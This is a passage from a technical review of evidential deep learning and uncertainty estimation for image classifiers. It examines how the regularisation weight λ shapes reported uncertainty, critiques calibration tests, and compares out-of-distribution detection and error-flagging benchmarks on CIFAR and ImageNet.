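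Surprisingly, training can cancel the effect of a larger training set on the Posterior Network's evidence. The formula for that evidence multiplies a density by the number of training examples in the class, so more examples would raise it if the density stayed the same. But the encoder and the density model train together, and their loss is lowest at a total concentration that depends on λ. Training can offset the larger count by spreading out the features, which lowers the density.

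The experiment is stronger evidence for the practical conclusion than for the theorem as its explanation. Shen and colleagues give 10⁻⁴ as their default λ. At that setting, the target's mutual information for an image with ten possible classes is at most about 0.0005, whatever the label noise. Their CIFAR-10 plot shows higher values, on an axis marked at 0.01 and 0.1. If they used the default in this experiment, the networks were far from the optimum.

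That would not be surprising, because once a clear image has 1,000 units of evidence for the right class, raising this to 10,000 lowers the data loss by only about 0.008 nats. Shen and colleagues also stopped training early, once the validation results no longer improved. So the theorem explains why the uncertainty need not vanish, but something else, perhaps the stopping rule, must help determine where it settles.

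### Aleatoric uncertainty that depends on λ

Aleatoric uncertainty should depend only on the data, but in the worked example it changes with λ. The effect is much larger with ten classes. For an image whose label is never in doubt, the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. The best output has a parameter of 1 + 1/λ for the right class and 1 for each of the other nine. Its expected entropy is 0.07 nats at λ = 0.001, 0.43 at λ = 0.01 and 1.49 at λ = 0.1, where the largest possible value is 2.30.

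The nine parameters equal to 1 cause this. At λ = 0.1, the right class has a parameter of 11 out of a total of 20, so the mean prediction gives it a probability of only 0.55. For the 70:30 input, a larger λ lowers the estimate instead, from 0.611 to 0.545, because the expected entropy of the flat Dirichlet on two classes is only 0.5.

Shen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.001 and 0.1, and the estimated aleatoric uncertainty did vary with λ. A small λ makes the problem negligible at the optimum, but it also reduces the epistemic uncertainty of every familiar input to almost zero.

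### Distributional uncertainty as a defence

Liu and colleagues accept that evidential methods do not reduce epistemic uncertainty to zero with unlimited data, but argue that these methods instead measure "distributional uncertainty", which is uncertainty about the class probabilities. A full Bayesian treatment has a distribution over the network's weights and, for given weights, a distribution over class probabilities. Evidential networks use a single set of weights, so they cannot express uncertainty about the weights.

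To support this, Liu and colleagues compared vacuity with mutual information and with the variance of the Dirichlet on MNIST and CIFAR-10. All three followed nearly the same trend as the total concentration α₀ changed. This is weak evidence, because all three are calculated from the same Dirichlet and, as Liu and colleagues prove, shrink roughly in proportion to 1/α₀. They would therefore agree just as closely if α₀ were meaningless.

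In a more informative comparison, Liu and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 images with snow, brightness changes, pixelation and noise. The three evidential measures rose similarly as the corruption worsened, while an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty followed a different pattern. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the evidential measures and the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty are different quantities, so a user who wants the ensemble's quantity cannot get it from the evidential network.

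The defence works if distributional uncertainty means how unusual an input is. A familiar input should then get the same low value with every large training set, which is what the fixed target provides. The defence does not work if α₀ is supposed to count observations, as Sensoy and colleagues intended.

### Total concentration as an energy score

Shen and colleagues explain the success of evidential methods at OOD detection by comparing them with energy-based detection, which Liu, Wang, Owens and Li proposed in 2020. That method starts from an ordinary classifier and defines the energy of an input as

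energy = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Logits of (5, 0, 0) and (2, −3, −3) give the same softmax probabilities, but their energies are −5.0 and −2.0. The second input has higher energy, so it counts as less familiar. If αₖ = exp(zₖ), the sum inside the logarithm in the energy formula is the total concentration α₀, so higher energy always means lower total concentration.

The energy method is also trained similarly. It minimises cross-entropy and adds a penalty when a familiar input's energy is above one threshold or an OOD input's energy is below another. Shen and colleagues set these thresholds to −ln(1/λ) and −ln K to match the evidential targets. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, they are −4.6 and −2.3. This training does not need the Dirichlet, which Shen and colleagues regard as a computational convenience.

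This interpretation fits Prior Networks best, because they train on OOD examples. Belief Matching and Posterior Networks have no loss term that raises the energy of unfamiliar inputs. They rely instead on the network producing smaller outputs when the features it learned are absent, or on a density model.

Hayta and colleagues make a compatible point about ordinary softmax networks. Without the 1 that evidential deep learning adds to each class's evidence, K/α₀ can exceed 1, so it can't be read as a share of unassigned belief. They call it a diagnostic of inverse concentration rather than vacuity.

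### Why a smaller λ detects better

If α₀ works as an energy score, a good detector should separate familiar and unfamiliar inputs as widely as possible. With ten classes and λ = 0.1, the target for a familiar image has α₀ = 20, only twice the flat Dirichlet's value of 10. With λ = 10⁻⁴, the target α₀ is 10,010, about a thousand times the flat value.

Shen and colleagues trained the same four methods on CIFAR-10 with λ at 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³, 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. They tested the trained models on house numbers, pictures of clothing, TinyImageNet photographs and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The average AUROC was generally higher for smaller λ.

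A researcher who chooses λ by detection score will therefore tend to choose a very small value. Such a small λ also makes the network output evidence equivalent to thousands of observations for every familiar input.

Shen and colleagues then tested whether the KL divergence matters. They replaced it with the squared difference between the logarithms of the output and target parameters, a loss that doesn't use Dirichlet distributions. The four methods detected OOD images about as well as before on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also performed similarly at finding ambiguous images using aleatoric uncertainty.

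The two losses also produced similar maps of uncertainty on the artificial clusters. Belief Matching could not separate the clusters from the empty space around them with either loss. Density models and OOD training examples made more difference on these clusters than the choice of loss, but neither gave a clear advantage on photographs.

However, the replacement loss is not equivalent to reverse KL when labels are noisy, because it averages the logarithms of the parameters instead of the parameters themselves. For an input with two equally frequent labels and λ = 0.01, the replacement loss is lowest at Dir(10, 10), while reverse KL is lowest at Dir(51, 51). Both give Dir(101, 1) for a clear input. A noisy input therefore looks much less familiar than a clear one under the replacement loss. This difference would rarely show in image collections with little label noise.

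### When the penalty leaves out the true class

The theorem does not cover the original 2018 loss. Shen and colleagues write that loss with a penalty on all the evidence, but in the original, Sensoy and colleagues remove the true class's evidence before computing the penalty. The sample-size test does not cover the original loss either, because none of its four methods uses it.

The difference between the two penalties is large at λ = 1, the weight that Sensoy and colleagues use from the tenth epoch onwards. Suppose there are two classes and an input always has the first label. With a penalty on all the evidence, the squared-error loss is lowest when the evidence for the right class is 0.75, which gives that class a probability of 0.64. Networks trained this way would be badly underconfident even on the clearest images. The original penalty ignores evidence for the right class, so the loss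 keeps falling as that evidence grows without limit.

For any input with noisy labels, the best amount of evidence is finite. The penalty applies to evidence for class k whenever the label is some other class, which happens with frequency 1 − θₖ. If this frequency is above zero, the average penalty keeps growing as evidence for class k increases, roughly in proportion to log αₖ. The data loss can fall only by a limited amount because it can't go below zero.

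For two classes, the average penalty is

λ [θ₁ g(α₂) + θ₂ g(α₁)], where g(a) = ln a − 1 + 1/a

Adding this to the average squared-error loss and minimising numerically gives the following results for λ = 1:

| Share of the more common label | Best total evidence | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | unlimited | 0 |
| 99% | 23.5 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.89 |

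*Two classes, unlimited data, original penalty with λ = 1.*

The learner has unlimited data about the inputs in all five rows, so any remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. Yet vacuity runs from 0 to 0.89, which supports Davies and colleagues' suspicion that the penalty confuses the two kinds of uncertainty. An input that is effectively a coin toss gets almost the same vacuity as one for which the network has no evidence, even though collecting more examples of the coin-toss input would not reduce its uncertainty.

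For comparison, the cross-entropy loss with a penalty on all the evidence would give every row a total concentration of 3 and a vacuity of 0.67. This vacuity does not measure ignorance, but at least it does not vary with the noise.

Vacuity does not distinguish inputs whose labels are random from inputs that the network hasn't learned enough to classify. Sensoy and colleagues might reply that the network behaves as intended, since they wanted the evidence to shrink to zero for examples that it cannot classify correctly, but both kinds of input fit that description.

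These are again optimal values, and training usually stops well short of unlimited evidence. Chen and colleagues measured the evidence on CIFAR-10 test images with and without the penalty. With it, total evidence for the wrong classes was close to zero, as expected. Evidence for the right class was also lower, even though the penalty doesn't apply to it. They attribute this to the loss acting mainly on the predicted probabilities, since the right class needs less evidence to reach the same probability when the wrong classes have little. They consider the penalty nonessential and find that it usually does little to improve uncertainty estimates.

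*Hyper Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Composite Classification Uncertainty* (2024) extends evidential deep learning to labels that name a set of possible classes. It keeps a penalty that exempts evidence for the true class, so that only evidence for the correct class or set can grow large, although the supporting proofs assume a more flexible network than may exist in practice.

Liu and colleagues object that the exemption makes the regularisation inconsistent, and they restore the penalty on all the evidence. This gives the loss a clear Bayesian meaning and removes the extra penalty on evidence that noisy labels cause. It also brings back the target whose total concentration depends on λ rather than on the amount of data.

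## Comparing reported uncertainty with the variation between retrained models

The amount of epistemic uncertainty an evidential model reports depends on λ, and judging whether that amount is right requires something to compare it with. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) base the comparison on ordinary classifiers. An ordinary classifier trained on a different sample of the same size would make a somewhat different prediction. They call the distribution of these predictions across training samples the reference distribution, and propose that a second-order distribution should match it.

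### Retraining on fresh samples

The reference distribution for an input x and a training set size N is the distribution of the class probabilities that the ordinary classifier assigns to x when its training set is a random sample of N examples. Estimating it takes four steps:

1. Draw a new training set of N examples.
2. Train the ordinary classifier on it, always with the same architecture, loss and optimiser.
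3. Record the class probabilities for x.
4. Repeat, for example 100 times, and treat the recorded vectors as samples from the reference distribution.

Step 1 needs an unlimited supply of new data, so the comparison is possible only in simulations. An ensemble trained on one shared dataset skips this step and varies only the starting weights, so its spread can differ from the reference distribution.

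For a coin, the ordinary classifier predicts the share of heads it has seen. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, that share has a standard deviation of 0.145 after ten tosses and 0.005 after 10,000. With λ = 0.1, the best output of evidential training is Dir(8, 4) in both cases. Its standard deviation of 0.13 is about right after ten tosses but nearly thirty times too large after 10,000.

### Averaging inside the loss or outside it

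Jürgens and colleagues sort evidential losses by when they average over the Dirichlet distribution. An inner loss averages the probability vectors and then scores the mean, while an outer loss scores each vector and then averages the scores. The table compares the two versions of cross-entropy for an input whose label is the first of two classes 70% of the time.

| Output | Inner loss | Outer loss | Mutual information |
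|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(7, 3) | 0.611 | 0.664 | 0.047 |
| Dir(70, 30) | 0.611 | 0.616 | 0.005 |
| Point mass at (0.7, 0.3) | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |

*Average cross-entropy per label, and mutual information, in nats.*

Dir(7, 3) and Dir(70, 30) fit equally well under the inner loss, although their epistemic uncertainties differ by a factor of nine. The labels leave α₀ undetermined, as in a Prior Network trained with ordinary cross-entropy, so its final value depends on the starting weights and the optimiser.

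Ordinary classifiers have the same redundancy, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. It is harmless there, and fixing one class's logit at zero removes it. In a Dirichlet network with αₖ = exp(zₖ), this would fix that class's parameter at 1, and the mean prediction alone would then determine α₀. Adding 1 to the evidence does not solve the problem for noisy inputs either. It only requires every parameter to be at least 1, and Dir(7, 3) and Dir(70, 30) both satisfy that while having the same mean.

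Even if training has a unique solution, the reported uncertainty need not match the spread of retrained models. For count data, the usual second-order distribution is a Gamma distribution over the average count, and each output gives a different prediction. Training picks the output whose predictions best fit the counts, regardless of how much retrained models vary.

A point mass is among the outputs that minimise the outer loss. Jürgens and colleagues prove this for any convex loss and any network flexible enough to output any distribution for each input, which extends the coin-toss argument of Bengs and colleagues to networks. The theorem does not show that a point mass is the only minimiser or that training moves towards one, and the latter has to be tested by experiment.

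### Lambda as a budget

Most evidential methods add a penalty to the data loss, often λ times the sum of the KL divergences from the outputs to the flat distribution. Jürgens and colleagues show that this is equivalent to minimising the data loss alone under an upper limit on that sum, set by λ. They call the limit a budget of epistemic uncertainty for the training points.

Strictly, the budget limits certainty. The outputs can move only so far in total from the flat distribution, so their total differential entropy cannot fall below a certain level. An outer loss rewards certainty, so the network uses the whole budget, and λ sets the total uncertainty over the training points.

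Once the mean is right, greater certainty does not reduce an inner loss. With a very small λ, the best output is therefore the flattest Dirichlet with the correct mean. For the 70:30 input, that is about Dir(1.96, 0.84), with a standard deviation of 0.24, regardless of the size of the training set.

The theorem on penalised losses is weaker than this reasoning. It states that for any data distribution, the output differs from the reference distribution for some λ and some input. This leaves open whether a well-chosen λ could make the two match for every input. One could prove a similar result for almost any method with an adjustable setting, because an absurd value will give a bad answer for some input.

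For a single coin tossed N times, a λ of about 1/N makes the variance of the Dirichlet nearly match the variance of the share of heads, which is θ(1 − θ)/N, where θ is the true probability of heads. But suppose the training data contain 10,000 tosses of one coin and ten of another. The best output has the same α₀ for both coins, so no single λ suits both. Collections of photographs also contain common and rare kinds of image. If the network gets close to the optimum, every λ is therefore wrong for some inputs, which is a stronger conclusion than the theorem's.

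### The simulation

Jürgens and colleagues then tested trained networks on an artificial problem with two classes and one input variable x. The training inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of the positive class is 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), which rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and falls back to 0.5. They examined the outputs for x between 0 and 1, so half of the range contains no training data.

The experiments used training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. For each size, training an ordinary network separately on 100 freshly drawn training sets gave an estimate of the reference distribution. The evidential networks had the same hidden layers and optimiser but two outputs instead of one.

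With the outer loss and no penalty, the 95% interval around the prediction was so narrow that the output was almost a point mass. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened the interval, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there was no training data. This happened at all three sample sizes. The inner loss gave more uncertainty in the plotted run, but other runs on the same data could look very different.

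They also measured the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They tried λ values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The distance stayed relatively high both inside and outside the range of the training data, and changing λ made no clear difference.

These distances are hard to interpret because even an ideal learner would not reach zero. The reference distribution is centred on the average prediction over many training sets, but a learner is trained on only one. If the 70:30 coin lands heads five times in ten tosses, a Bayesian learner with a flat prior will predict Dir(6, 6), which is centred on 0.5, while the reference is centred on 0.7. The two distributions are at least 0.2 apart even though the learner has made no mistake. A comparison with an ensemble or a Bayesian network would have shown how small a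 distance is achievable, but the experiment includes neither.

A further experiment does not depend on the choice of reference. Jürgens and colleagues trained each kind of evidential network 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the starting weights. The Dirichlet parameters varied widely between runs with the inner loss and were still growing after 15,000 epochs with the outer loss. A penalty reduced the variation and slowed the growth. Both results are failures because a measure of what the 1,000 examples leave unknown should not depend on the random starting weights or on when training stops.

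### What retraining does not reveal

Jürgens and colleagues present the reference distribution as what one should expect from an evidential network with a matching architecture, loss and optimiser. The distribution depends on those choices, and they do not regard it as the true epistemic uncertainty. A classifier that ignores its training data and always predicts 0.5 has a reference distribution of zero width, although it has learned nothing.

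Even a sensible classifier can have this problem. A coin with two heads always lands heads, so every training set leads to the prediction 1, and the reference distribution is a point mass even when N = 1. But someone who has seen one toss of an unknown coin is far from certain, and the Bayesian posterior, Dir(2, 1), has a standard deviation of 0.24. The variation between retrained models depends on how noisy the labels are as well as how many there are, so it may understate ignorance in image collections with little label noise.

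Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), two of whom had worked on the reference distribution, make a related criticism in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*. They divide a model's expected error into label noise, variance and bias. Variance is the variation between retrained models, and bias is the gap between their average prediction and the truth. Like variance, bias comes from a lack of knowledge, but the disagreement between models does not include it.

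In one example, an ensemble has to learn a regression curve that oscillates quickly in a region with almost no noise. The regularisation that keeps the networks from overfitting also kept them from learning the oscillations. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was low there, and its estimate of the noise was far too high. Retraining on fresh samples would not expose such an error if every network smoothed the curve in the same way.

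Jiménez and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty cannot be represented completely, because bias depends on the unknown true probabilities. This conclusion is too strong when each input has several labels, because the pair method of Johnson and colleagues can then estimate the average squared gap between predicted and true probabilities, which includes the bias, for inputs like those in the training data.

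### Ranking inputs and measuring amounts

Evidential networks can detect OOD inputs well even though they output the wrong amounts of uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues argue that detection only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty. They suspect that the scores act as estimates of how densely the training data fill the feature space, but say this needs more research.

Absolute amounts of uncertainty matter when a decision has a cost. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) simulates a clinic that can refer patients to a panel of specialists at a cost of 0.06 each. All patients have a predicted probability near 0.5. For some, the true probability is also about 0.5. The others belong to hidden subtypes with a true probability of 0.12 or 0.88.

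In this simulation, when the mean prediction is 0.5, the expected gain from a referral is 2σ² − 0.06, where σ² is the variance of the true probability among patients with the same prediction. Referral is therefore worthwhile only if σ² is above 0.03. For the hidden subtypes, σ² is 0.144 and the gain is 0.23. A model that divided every variance by ten would rank the patients just as well, but its variance for the hidden subtypes would be 0.014, and the clinic would refer nobody.

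Similarly, in the simulation, the uncorrected variances ranked the patients correctly but were too low for those with hidden subtypes. They worked as well as the corrected variances when the clinic referred every patient with a positive predicted gain. But when the clinic raised the threshold to about 0.06, using them meant it referred no patients with hidden subtypes. With corrected variances, the results stayed close to the best possible at every threshold from zero upwards.

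### Tests with one label per input

Nobody can draw a hundred fresh training sets for a real problem, so several recent studies compare a model's outputs with held-out labels instead. They test ensembles and related methods, but not evidential networks.

Some tests examine an ensemble's credal set, defined here as all weighted averages of its members' predictions. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (Mortier, Bengs and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test of whether at least one of these averages is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the label frequencies. The test uses the same weights for every input. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights vary with the input, since different members may be better in different regions of the input space.

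The newer test first trains a small network on separate data to set the weights. It then measures the calibration error of the combined prediction on test images. To estimate how much error could arise by chance, it repeatedly draws artificial labels from the combined prediction and computes the error for each draw. The set fails if the real error exceeds 95% of these artificial errors.

Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues applied the test to ensembles of ten networks and to dropout networks that each made ten predictions per image. They used two measures of calibration error, one based on KL divergence and one on squared error.

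| Model | CIFAR-10: KL | CIFAR-10: squared | CIFAR-100: KL | CIFAR-100: squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, ResNet-18 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Ensemble, VGG-19 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Dropout 0.2, ResNet-18 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Dropout 0.2, VGG-19 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Dropout 0.5, ResNet-18 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Dropout 0.5, VGG-19 | fail | fail | pass | fail |

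*The numbers after "Dropout" are the shares of units switched off.*

The ensembles do best, but the results depend heavily on the error measure, and every model fails on CIFAR-100 under squared error. The test is also easy to pass. It can detect sets that are too narrow or in the wrong place but not sets that are too wide, because a set that contains every possible probability vector always includes a calibrated choice. The dropout network that passed three times with half its units switched off classified only 51% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

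The simple average of the ten predictions led to the same conclusion as the learned weights in all 24 comparisons. These results therefore describe the calibration of the average prediction and provide little evidence about whether the width of the sets measures ignorance.

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a direct test of the variance. The test takes all inputs for which a two-class model outputs the same second-order distribution, and compares the model's variance with the average squared gap between the members' predictions and the actual frequency of the positive label. The model is "epistemically calibrated" if the two agree.

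However, the average squared gap equals the variance plus the squared error of the mean prediction. Subtracting the variance therefore leaves only the squared error of the mean prediction, as the proof in Hoarau's appendix also shows. If half of the labels are positive, an ensemble that predicts 0.4 and 0.6 and one that predicts 0.1 and 0.9 both get a perfect score, although their variances are 0.01 and 0.16. The test cannot detect a wrong amount of epistemic uncertainty when the mean is right.

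Hoarau split CIFAR-10 into ten two-class problems and found errors of about 0.01 or less for dropout networks and ensembles, and 0.04 for random forests. Part of the difference may come from the estimation method, which sorts inputs into bins and averages each member's predictions within a bin. This averaging cancels some of the disagreement on only one side of the comparison.

### Tests with two labels per input

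Pairs of independent labels do make the variance testable, as the two doctors' opinions did for the X-rays. Ciosek and colleagues use such pairs to define a second-order calibration error. It adds the average gap between the predicted and actual share of positive labels to the same gap for pairs in which both labels are positive. Suppose a network outputs Dir(1, 1) for scans that are all equally likely to be labelled positive or negative. Its mean is right, but it predicts that both labels will be positive in a third of pairs instead of a quarter, so the error is 0 + 0.083.

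A model rarely gives exactly the same output twice, so some smoothing is necessary. Ahdritz and colleagues group the outputs into bins. Ciosek and colleagues instead add a little random noise to the mean and variance and fit polynomials that predict the labels from the noisy values. With n pairs, the expected error of their estimate shrinks as 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, and they prove that no method can shrink it faster than 1/√n. The guarantee covers only the noisy outputs, so a user who wants it has to use the noisy outputs in practice.

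The fitted polynomials can also correct the mean and variance. Ciosek and colleagues trained an ensemble of 20 networks on only 24 examples, so that its variance would be almost uninformative. A correction based on 20,000 pairs of labels raised the correlation between this variance and the true one from 0.10 to 0.74 and reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04. This shows that the correction can work, but the setup is unrealistic, because anyone with that many pairs would train the ensemble on more than 24 examples. The correction should also work on Dirichlet networks, since it needs only a mean and a variance, but Ciosek and colleagues did not test this.

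Ahdritz and colleagues tested ordinary ensembles on CIFAR-10H, in which at least 50 people labelled each photograph. They compared each model's aleatoric uncertainty with the average entropy of the human labels for similar predictions. The mean error was 0.50 for a single network and 0.31 for an ensemble of eight. An Epinet, which adds a small module with random inputs to one network, also had an error of 0.31. The correction that Ahdritz and colleagues propose had an error of 0.31 with two labels per image, 0.09 with ten and 0.03 with fifty.

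These errors are puzzlingly large. The average entropy of the human labels is only 0.17, so a model that always estimated zero aleatoric uncertainty should have had an error of 0.17, well below the ensemble's. The reported errors may use a different average from the one described. If so, the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the error values.

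## What the scores can do in practice

Uncertainty scores can rank inputs usefully even when their values are wrong. Researchers have tested such scores for three abilities: detection, where OOD inputs get higher scores; error flagging, where inputs the network misclassifies get higher scores; and separation, where the aleatoric part responds to label noise but not to a shortage of training data, and the epistemic part does the reverse.

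An ordinary softmax classifier can already attempt detection and error flagging. Evidential and distilled networks are also supposed to separate types of uncertainty, but good detection results do not show that they do.

### Good detection without separation

A high AUROC for detecting OOD inputs doesn't show that a score separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose we label 30% of an ordinary softmax network's uncertainty score "epistemic" and the other 70% "aleatoric". The two parts add up to the total, as they should, but the split contains no information about the cause of the uncertainty. The "epistemic" part still has the same AUROC as the whole score, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. On CIFAR-10, with clearly different images as the OOD inputs, Hofman and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.912 for a softmax network and 0.890 for an evidential network.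 The fake epistemic score would therefore have had a higher AUROC than the evidential one.

This is an example of what de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) call the "total uncertainty trap" in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. Total uncertainty rises with both noise and ignorance, so a method that reported it as both the aleatoric and the epistemic estimate would pass any test that only checks whether the first rises with noise and the second with ignorance. De Jong and colleagues therefore also require orthogonality, which means that each estimate should stay the same when only the other's cause changes.

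Detecting unfamiliar inputs and flagging errors can also conflict. A network may correctly classify a blurred photograph of a cat that is unlike anything in its training data. A good detector would flag this photograph, but a good error flag would not, because the classification is correct. The reverse applies when the network misclassifies a sharp photograph of a familiar kind.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

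Shen and colleagues compared nine methods using four collections of OOD inputs: house numbers, pictures of clothing, TinyImageNet photographs and corrupted versions of the familiar test images. The table averages the AUROC over all four.

| Method | CIFAR-10: mutual information | CIFAR-10: differential entropy | CIFAR-100: mutual information | CIFAR-100: differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
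| Prior Network, reverse KL | 0.760 | 0.798 | 0.706 | 0.700 |
| Belief Matching | 0.943 | 0.941 | 0.706 | 0.679 |
| Posterior Network | 0.918 | 0.927 | 0.673 | 0.704 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 0.200 | 0.630 | 0.487 | 0.546 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.669 | 0.665 |
| Evidential, Fisher information | 0.899 | 0.914 | 0.680 | 0.675 |
| Ensemble distillation | 0.933 | 0.936 | 0.757 | 0.809 |
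| Dropout distillation | 0.878 | 0.911 | 0.588 | 0.505 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 0.949 | 0.945 | 0.732 | 0.812 |

*Average AUROC over four collections of OOD images.*

On CIFAR-10, bootstrap distillation, whose teachers are networks trained on different subsets of the data, leads Belief Matching by 0.006, which is no larger than the typical variation between Belief Matching runs. On CIFAR-100, the students of separately trained networks are clearly ahead, by about 0.05 with mutual information and 0.11 with differential entropy. Differential entropy also depends on the mean prediction, so some of the larger lead may reflect total uncertainty rather than disagreement between the teachers.

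Distillation alone does not guarantee useful scores. Shen and colleagues made the dropout student by training one network, running it 100 times with random units switched off, and distilling the results. This student ranked near the bottom on CIFAR-100. The original self-distribution distillation trains teacher and student together, so this result may not apply to it. The bootstrap student also failed on a test in a way that the averages don't show. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, its mutual information had an AUROC of 0.534, little better than chance, while the Prior Network reached 0.729.

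The Natural Posterior Network's AUROC of 0.200 on CIFAR-10 means it usually scored unfamiliar images as more familiar than the real test images. Hofman and colleagues later found the same inversion, with AUROCs of 0.256 and 0.220, so it is unlikely to be specific to one training setup.

The November 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues includes an ordinary softmax network and a full ensemble, both of which are missing from the comparison by Shen and colleagues. For ImageNet, the benchmark's "near" OOD images show categories that resemble the training categories, and its "far" images show textures and wild plants and animals.

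| Method | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Softmax network, temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior Network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Same ensemble, credal score | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

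*AUROC, averaged over three runs.*

The evidential network does worse than the softmax network in every column, and the Posterior Network is close to chance on ImageNet. The Posterior Network's encoder had to fit 1,000 classes into a 16-dimensional latent space, so a different configuration might do better. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single number fitted on held-out data, closes more than half of the gap to the ensemble on far ImageNet images.

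The two ensemble rows use the same ten trained networks and differ only in the score. Switching to the credal score, the interval-based measure of epistemic uncertainty that credal distillation also uses, improved detection in all four columns. On far CIFAR-10 images, this switch improved detection more than replacing one network with ten did.

In *Don't Collapse Your Features* (May 2026), Ray also found that evidential deep learning did slightly worse than a softmax network on CIFAR-10. Averaged over three OOD collections, the AUROC was 0.858 for the evidential network, 0.867 for the softmax network and 0.883 for an ensemble of five. A detector that uses the softmax network's features to measure an image's distance from its near neighbours in the training set reached 0.897. On images of pure noise, however, the evidential network beat the softmax network, 0.937 to 0.914.

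These differences are too small to trust individually, because Ray trained most of the baselines only once. The softmax network also seems undertrained. It classified 87.1% of test images correctly, while the ensemble of five networks with the same architecture reached 95.3%, a larger gain than averaging usually gives.

Ray's own detector averaged 0.948. Its final training stage used SVHN images, though not the ones in the test. Access to SVHN does not explain the lead, because a variant that used only noise at that stage still scored 0.922 on SVHN, well above every baseline. A better underlying network might explain it, since the detector's network had 93% accuracy and the distance-based baselines used the network with 87%.

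None of these tests includes adversarial attacks, which Kopetzki and colleagues (2021) studied on Dirichlet-based models in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*. They found that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input could make the uncertainty estimates unreliable for detecting errors, and that attacks aimed at the estimates themselves could make familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to tell apart. The study predates many of the methods compared here, but a high AUROC on ordinary photographs still doesn't show that a method resists such attacks.

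### Flagging errors

Shen and colleagues also tested how well the total uncertainty of the same nine methods flags errors, and they report a clear advantage for distillation. Their figures do not bear that out. Here are five of the methods on CIFAR-100:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Belief Matching | 54.3 | 0.826 |
| Evidential deep learning | 62.9 | 0.849 |
| Evidential, Fisher information | 55.9 | 0.861 |
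| Ensemble distillation | 65.0 | 0.853 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 65.4 | 0.857 |

*Accuracy in per cent. The score is 1 minus the highest predicted probability.*

The Fisher-information variant of evidential deep learning has the highest AUROC, and it also comes first on CIFAR-10, with 0.904 against 0.902 for bootstrap distillation. But it misclassifies far more CIFAR-100 images than the distilled students do. The AUROC measures only how well a network ranks its own errors, not how many it makes.

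Distillation has an advantage when a classifier answers only the images it is most certain about, but that advantage comes from accuracy. Suppose two classifiers are each less certain about every image they get wrong than about any image they get right, and one is right on 65 images in 100 while the other is right on 56. If each answers only the 60 images it is most certain about, the more accurate one makes no errors and the other makes four.

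Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found the same pattern on ImageNet. They reimplemented 18 methods on a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, and trained each with five random seeds. Most methods ranked their errors about as well as an ordinary softmax network, with AUROCs within 0.014 of that network's. Evidential deep learning and the Posterior Network ranked theirs considerably better but classified images less accurately. Their advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy from all methods.

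Selective classification takes accuracy into account because it counts errors on the images a system still answers. Hofman and colleagues had each system reject more and more images and measured its average accuracy on the rest. On ImageNet, the ensemble scored 0.935, the softmax network 0.927, evidential deep learning 0.907 and the Posterior Network 0.879. On CIFAR-10, all four scored between 0.987 and 0.997, a range too narrow to distinguish them well.

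CIFAR-10 is also a poor guide to larger problems. When Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiments on it, the order of the methods changed substantially on nine of thirteen tasks. On ImageNet, the methods' ability to rank errors stayed almost constant as image corruption reduced accuracy to below 25%, whereas on CIFAR-10 it declined along with accuracy.

### Correlation between the two parts

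If the aleatoric and epistemic estimates measure different things, some images should have a high value of one and a low value of the other. Mucsányi and colleagues checked this for the twelve methods in their benchmark that output a second-order distribution, including evidential deep learning and the Posterior Network. They measured the rank correlation between expected entropy (the aleatoric estimate) and mutual information (the epistemic estimate) across test images, which is 1 when both put the images in the same order. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10.

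For evidential networks, some of this correlation follows from the Dirichlet. Suppose there are ten classes and all the evidence favours one of them. Raising the evidence from 10 to 100 lowers the mutual information from 0.190 to 0.035 nats and the expected entropy from 1.49 to 0.43 nats. So on images with evidence for only one class, both estimates fall as evidence grows, even if the labels contain no noise.

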